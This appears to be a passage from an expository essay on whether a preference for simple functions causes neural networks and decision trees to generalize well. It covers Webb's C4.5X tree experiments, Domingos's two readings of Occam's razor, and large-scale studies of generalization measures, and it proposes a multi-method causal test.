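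It is also difficult to change complexity alone. Geoffrey Webb's *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (1996) compares a rule for ages 20 to 40 with a rule for ages 20 to 30 or 30 to 40. The second rule is longer but covers the same people, so it is equally accurate. Changing only a function's description therefore never affects accuracy, while changing the function itself alters its predictions as well as its complexity. An experiment can instead vary the learner's preference, meaning how often it ends up with simple or complex functions. The causal question is whether shifting that preference towards complex functions causes the loss of accuracy.

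### What else each intervention changes

The table gives the most likely alternative cause for each kind of intervention, with the main observations on each side.

| Intervention | Possible other cause | Evidence for the other cause | Evidence for a role of complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger initial weights | Training becomes harder | With squared error, ReLU networks lost accuracy too, although their prior hardly changed | With cross-entropy, tanh networks lost much more accuracy than ReLU networks |
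| Training on random labels first | The weights stay close to a bad starting point | Momentum alone recovered nearly all the lost accuracy | The inaccurate networks had contorted class boundaries |
| New activation function | The training data become easier or harder to fit | A curve chosen for low training loss gave most of the gain on one regression task | The Fourier network fitted its training pixels perfectly but predicted the others no better than noise |
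| Penalty or reward | The outputs change in size, and confidence with them | One sensitivity measure predicted test loss but not the number of errors | The effective-degree penalty raised accuracy, which does not depend on the size of the outputs |
| Rescaled signals in CLIP | Pretrained features become less useful | Scaling the transformer's signals either up or down lowered accuracy on corrupted images | No smoothed ResNet did worse than the original on the CIFAR test sets |
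| Forced disagreement | A model must be wrong wherever the first model is right | Inaccurate ensemble members had learned functions that new networks picked up about as consistently as the true labels | On the collages, the additional models used parts that are harder to learn |

The experiment with larger initial weights is the most informative because the ReLU networks of Mingard and colleagues serve roughly as a control group. They received the same treatment as the tanh networks, but their prior hardly changed. The control is imperfect because large inputs push a tanh neuron, but not an active ReLU neuron, onto the flat part of its curve, where training hardly changes its weights. However, the researchers' prediction from the prior also matched the complexity of the learned functions, which would be unlikely if a training problem were responsible.

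A model forced to disagree with an accurate one loses accuracy whether it is simple or complex, so this loss provides almost no evidence about whether simplicity causes good generalization.

Training on random labels is harder to judge. Teney and colleagues argue that the architecture is a common cause of the complexity before and after training. In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024), networks with deliberately bad starting weights generalized poorly, but two topological complexity measures were not higher for them with some architectures and datasets. Either the poor generalization occurred without added complexity, or the measures did not capture the complexity that mattered.

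A cause also cannot always be separated from a by-product. In Mehta and colleagues' sine networks, similar images produced unrelated hidden signals, which made the function complex and also meant that a training step on one image did not help with another. The networks' failure could therefore be described as a training problem or as a result of their preference for complexity. Both descriptions refer to the same mechanism, so no experiment on such a network could remove one and keep the other.

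### What random added complexity can show

Most complex functions that fit a training set are inaccurate, regardless of how the learner finds them. In the seven-bit system, 2^64 functions fit the 64 training examples, but only about 83 million of these, or one in 220 billion, get at least 90% of the other 64 inputs right. An intervention that adds complexity without regard to the target will almost always lead to a function below that threshold, so if accuracy was high before, it has to fall.

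These losses show that the network's original inductive bias contained information about the target, but simplicity may not be essential to good generalization. As the example of the learner with a complexity ceiling illustrated, having few functions to choose from limits the error, whether those functions are simple or complex, as long as one of them fits the data.

Webb objects that the proofs used to defend Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, hold for any preference that singles out a small set of functions. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) also disputes that such results prove the razor.

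*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) defends a qualified version of the principle, applied to sets of functions. A learner that picks the function with the fewest training errors from a set will probably do nearly as well on new data as the best function in that set. The simpler the set, the smaller the likely shortfall, so choosing a simpler set can give a better guarantee. But the best function in a simple set may itself be inaccurate. Suppose it has a 30% error rate on new data and the shortfall is at most 2 points, while the best function in a richer set has a 5% error rate and the shortfall is at most 10 points. The richer set has the better guarantee, an error rate of at most 15% rather than 32%. Prior knowledge about which functions could be accurate therefore limits how far the argument favours simplicity.

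This agrees with the matching claim. It also suggests a control that the experiments lack, which is to shift a network's preference to a different set of functions that is equally small and simple. If accuracy fell as much as it does with added complexity, the original functions must have had some other property that suited the target.

### Webb's decision trees

The classic counterexample to the simplicity claim comes from decision trees. Webb tested what he called the Occam thesis, which holds that if two plausible classifiers give the same answer on every training example, the simpler one is more often than not more accurate on new examples.

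Webb started from C4.5, a widely used program for building trees. C4.5 stops dividing the data once the tree accounts adequately for the training examples, so large regions without any examples get the label of whichever side of the last threshold they fall on. In Webb's illustration, each example has two values, A and B. The program puts one threshold at A = 5 and labels everything below it positive, because the three training examples there are positive. None of those three has a B above 5, and all five examples in the dataset that do are negative. A new example with a low A and a high B therefore resembles three positive examples in its A value and five negative examples in its B value.

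Webb's program, C4.5X, looks for such regions at the end of every branch and scores each possible label with

(P + 1) / (T + 2)

where *T* is the number of similar training examples and *P* is the number of those with the label in question. Three out of three gives 0.80, and five out of five gives about 0.86. The program therefore adds a branch that labels the empty region negative. Because it only relabels regions without training examples, the new tree gives the same answer as the old one on all the training data.

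The test used 13 datasets, most of them medical. Webb randomly split each one into 80% for training and 20% for testing, repeated this 100 times, and applied C4.5X to both the full trees and the trees that C4.5 had pruned (simplified by removing branches). The table shows four of the results for the full trees.

| Dataset | Accuracy of original trees | Accuracy with added branches | Average size of original trees | Average size with added branches |
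|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland heart disease | 72.8% | 74.4% | 66.7 nodes | 100.2 nodes |
| Glass type | 74.0% | 75.3% | 43.0 nodes | 69.7 nodes |
| Pima diabetes | 70.2% | 71.3% | 164.8 nodes | 238.8 nodes |
| Hypothyroid | 99.51% | 99.46% | 29.4 nodes | 47.5 nodes |

The trees usually grew by about half. Of the 26 comparisons, 15 showed a statistically significant gain in accuracy and two showed a significant loss. Both losses were on the hypothyroid data, and Webb could not explain them. No gain was larger than 1.6 points. The 100 splits of each dataset reuse the same examples, which makes the significance tests too likely to find a difference, and three of the datasets describe the same patients with different labels. Still, average accuracy rose on 12 of the 13 datasets, with and without pruning.

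### Replies to Webb

One reply is that Webb counted nodes, which measures the length of a description. He acknowledges that he tested only this kind of simplicity, and his example of the two age rules shows that the length can change while the function stays the same. But in his experiment the function did change. In the illustration, a single straight boundary gains a corner, so the new function is more complex by most standards, though its total variation is not necessarily higher.

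Another reply is that C4.5X adds a branch only where similar examples support it, so the added complexity was far from random. Webb writes that his results give no support to complexity for its own sake. On eight of the 13 datasets, adding branches to pruned trees gave better results than adding them to full trees, so removing some branches and adding others both helped. According to an abstract on Webb's page about Occam's razor, the two steps can complement each other because pruning uses only local information, whereas adding branches draws on examples from elsewhere in the tree. The experiment refutes the simplicity claim for trees of this kind but is compatible with the matching claim.

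Webb also reports a 1995 finding by Patrick Murphy that supports matching more directly. On artificial tasks, a preference for small or large trees worked well when a tree of that size best described the target.

The result is hard for compression theories of learning to explain. In the two-part code of Marty and colleagues, a longer model is better only if it shortens the encoding of the training labels by more than the length it adds. The new branches lengthen the tree without shortening the encoding of the labels, so a code that adds length for each node will always favour the original tree. Webb draws this conclusion about methods that minimize description length. A defender could choose a code that gives the larger trees shorter descriptions, but would then need an independent reason for choosing it.

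### Simplicity as a goal and as a sign of accuracy

In papers from 1998 and 1999, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos distinguished two principles that are both called Occam's razor. The first is that if two models are equally accurate on new data, the simpler one is better because simplicity is desirable in itself. The second is that if two models have the same *training* error, the simpler one is better because it will probably be more accurate on new data. Domingos considered the first principle largely uncontroversial, but he thought the second was false if taken literally.

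Experiments on simplicity bias bear only on the second principle. People may have good reasons to want a simple network, such as its being easier to understand, but an accuracy test doesn't evaluate those reasons. Webb also accepts simplicity on practical grounds.

Boosting, which trains one classifier after another and pools their answers, is a common argument against the second principle. Its error on new data can keep falling as classifiers are added, long after its training error has reached zero. This is strong evidence against judging models by their number of parts, but weaker evidence about the complexity of the functions they compute, because pooling many irregular functions can give a smoother one.

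Domingos later proposed that researchers judge a model by the search that produced it. In *Beyond Occam's Razor* (2000), he accepts the odd-sounding consequence that the same hypothesis has different expected errors depending on how a program generated it. An example shows why this is reasonable. A useless rule has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching 20 random yes-or-no labels. If the first rule a program tries matches all 20, it is probably a good rule. The same rule, with the same complexity, is less convincing if it was one of a million the program tried, because one of those would probably match by luck.

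The complexity of the function a neural network learns is only part of the evidence about its accuracy. An intervention can change both which function training finds and how training arrives at it.

### Complexity measures across thousands of networks

Another way to look for causes is to train many networks with different settings and see which measures predict their accuracy. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, did this with more than 10,000 convolutional networks and over 40 measures. The networks in the main set varied in seven settings, such as depth, learning rate and weight decay, with three options for each, giving 2,187 combinations. Training stopped when the loss reached 0.01, so differences in fit could not explain differences in test accuracy.

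Their main concern was that complexity and generalization might share a common cause. For instance, a lower learning rate could raise a complexity measure and separately widen the gap between training and test accuracy, so the two would be correlated even if complexity had no effect. The researchers therefore calculated two scores. The first compares how the measure and the gap order every pair of networks. It is 1 if the orders always agree, −1 if they always disagree and 0 if they are unrelated. The second makes the same comparison only within groups of networks that differ in a single setting, then averages over the seven settings. A measure that depended solely on network depth would score 0.362 on the first but only 0.11 on the second.

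| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound (how far each layer can stretch its input) | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Size of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm (products of weights along every route through the network) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness bound (how easily changes to the weights raise training error) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Networks that were more complex by the spectral bound tended to have smaller generalization gaps. This measure alone would suggest that complexity improves generalization.

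Changing one setting at a time does not fully remove the common cause, because a single setting can still affect both the measure and the gap. Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a measure still carried information about the gap once they knew up to two of the settings. They call their scoring method only a small step towards establishing causes.

They also explain why adding a measure to the loss is a poor causal test. The penalty may make training harder, or training may already keep the measure low, so that an explicit penalty changes little. This could be why the Jacobian penalty did not help ViT-Tiny in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. A failed penalty is therefore weak evidence that the measure is unimportant.

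### Average success and complete failure

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging because, they argued, a theory should hold in every setting it covers, and an average can hide cases where it fails completely. They compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect (depth, width, learning rate, dataset or number of training examples) and checked whether each of 24 measures predicted which network would have the larger generalization gap. They repeated each comparison with different random seeds and discarded differences small enough to be noise.

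Each of the 24 measures predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one change of settings. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but none was reliable for depth. Width was hard to assess because it barely affected the gap, so only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after the researchers removed the noise.

The support vector machine illustrates the causal problem. This linear classifier puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, and a valid upper limit on its error depends on the size of its weights. Yet doubling all the weights after training doesn't move the boundary, so no answer changes. Small weights result from how the data and the training rule interact, so they can indicate low error without causing it.

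Even a real cause could fail the worst-case test. If extra depth made a network's functions more complex, which lowered accuracy, but also gave it better features, which raised accuracy more, a complexity measure would predict the wrong direction even though complexity did harm. Also, most of the 24 measures are computed from the network's weights, so their failures are not direct evidence against measures of the function itself, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity or total variation.

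### Later studies of generalization measures

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that small changes in training can reverse the behaviour of a measure. They trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST with increasing amounts of data. With one common training algorithm, the path norm fell steadily from about 100,000. With another, at the same learning rate, it fluctuated around 0.1. Test error hardly differed. Another well-regarded measure was more stable, but it gave almost the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty.

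The error limit based on P(S), the probability that random weights fit the training set, did better. It ranked the three datasets correctly and rose smoothly as the researchers corrupted more of the labels. P(S) is high when the functions a network is biased toward include ones that fit the data, whether or not those functions are simple. The limit's success therefore supports the matching claim more than the simplicity claim. But Zhang and Louis point out that the limit leaves out the training algorithm, so it cannot explain any accuracy that training adds.

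Cheng and colleagues tested complexity together with sharpness, without combining them in a fixed formula. They compared only pairs of networks in which one was lower on both measures, and counted how often that network still had the larger gap in loss. Suitable choices of the two measures predicted the gap well across many architectures and datasets, which suggests that earlier studies lost information by merging the two into one number.

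Penalizing a quantity can improve a network even if that quantity doesn't explain why some networks generalize better than others. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, often improves accuracy, but the size of a network's weights is an unreliable guide to how well it generalizes. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten changes the size of the weights but none of the outputs.

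Zhang and colleagues analyzed fine-tuned CLIP models separately by training recipe because recipes that use mixup shift both the effective degree and the accuracy gap. Pooling all the models could have created or hidden a correlation between the two.

### A cleaner test

Each existing experiment meets some of the requirements for a good causal test. Mingard and colleagues used targets of known complexity and a learner that directly excluded functions above a complexity ceiling, but they had one main way to bias a network toward more complex functions. Teney and colleagues varied the prefactor in small steps on tasks with a clear rule, but did not check whether other ways of reaching the same complexity gave the same accuracy.

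A better test would keep the architecture fixed and vary complexity in at least three independent ways, such as changing the size of the initial weights, using a prefactor that changes during training, and adding a penalty that can be positive or negative and does not depend on the size of the outputs. It would apply each method at about five strengths and train every network, as far as possible, to the same loss and perfect training accuracy. The researchers would have to report how many networks missed these targets, because the ones that succeed at an extreme setting may be unusual.

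The targets should range from simple to complex, and each should have a rule that a network can learn from examples. The remainder tasks have such rules, but shuffled strings do not. With such targets, the three claims predict different curves of accuracy against complexity.

| Claim | Simple target | Complex target with a learnable rule | Different methods, equal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Accuracy falls as complexity rises | Accuracy falls as complexity rises | Similar accuracy |
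| Matching | Accuracy peaks at low complexity | Accuracy peaks at higher complexity | Similar accuracy |
| By-product | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | Different accuracy |

The last column matters most for judging whether simplicity causes good generalization. If large initial weights and a negative penalty produced equally complex functions but only the large weights lowered accuracy, something other than complexity must have caused the loss. ReLU networks with enlarged weights could again serve as a control.

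Experiments need to test several levels of complexity to detect a peak in accuracy. Comparing only a standard network with a very complex one will show a loss under both the simplicity and the matching claims, even if a moderate increase in complexity would have improved accuracy.

The test would take little compute. Three methods, five strengths, three targets and 16 random seeds make 720 small networks, far fewer than Jiang and colleagues trained. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, the difference between two averages of 16 networks has a standard error of about 0.7 points. That is precise enough to detect losses as large as those in most of the Boolean and initialization experiments, but not the differences of a point or less that are common in the CLIP results.
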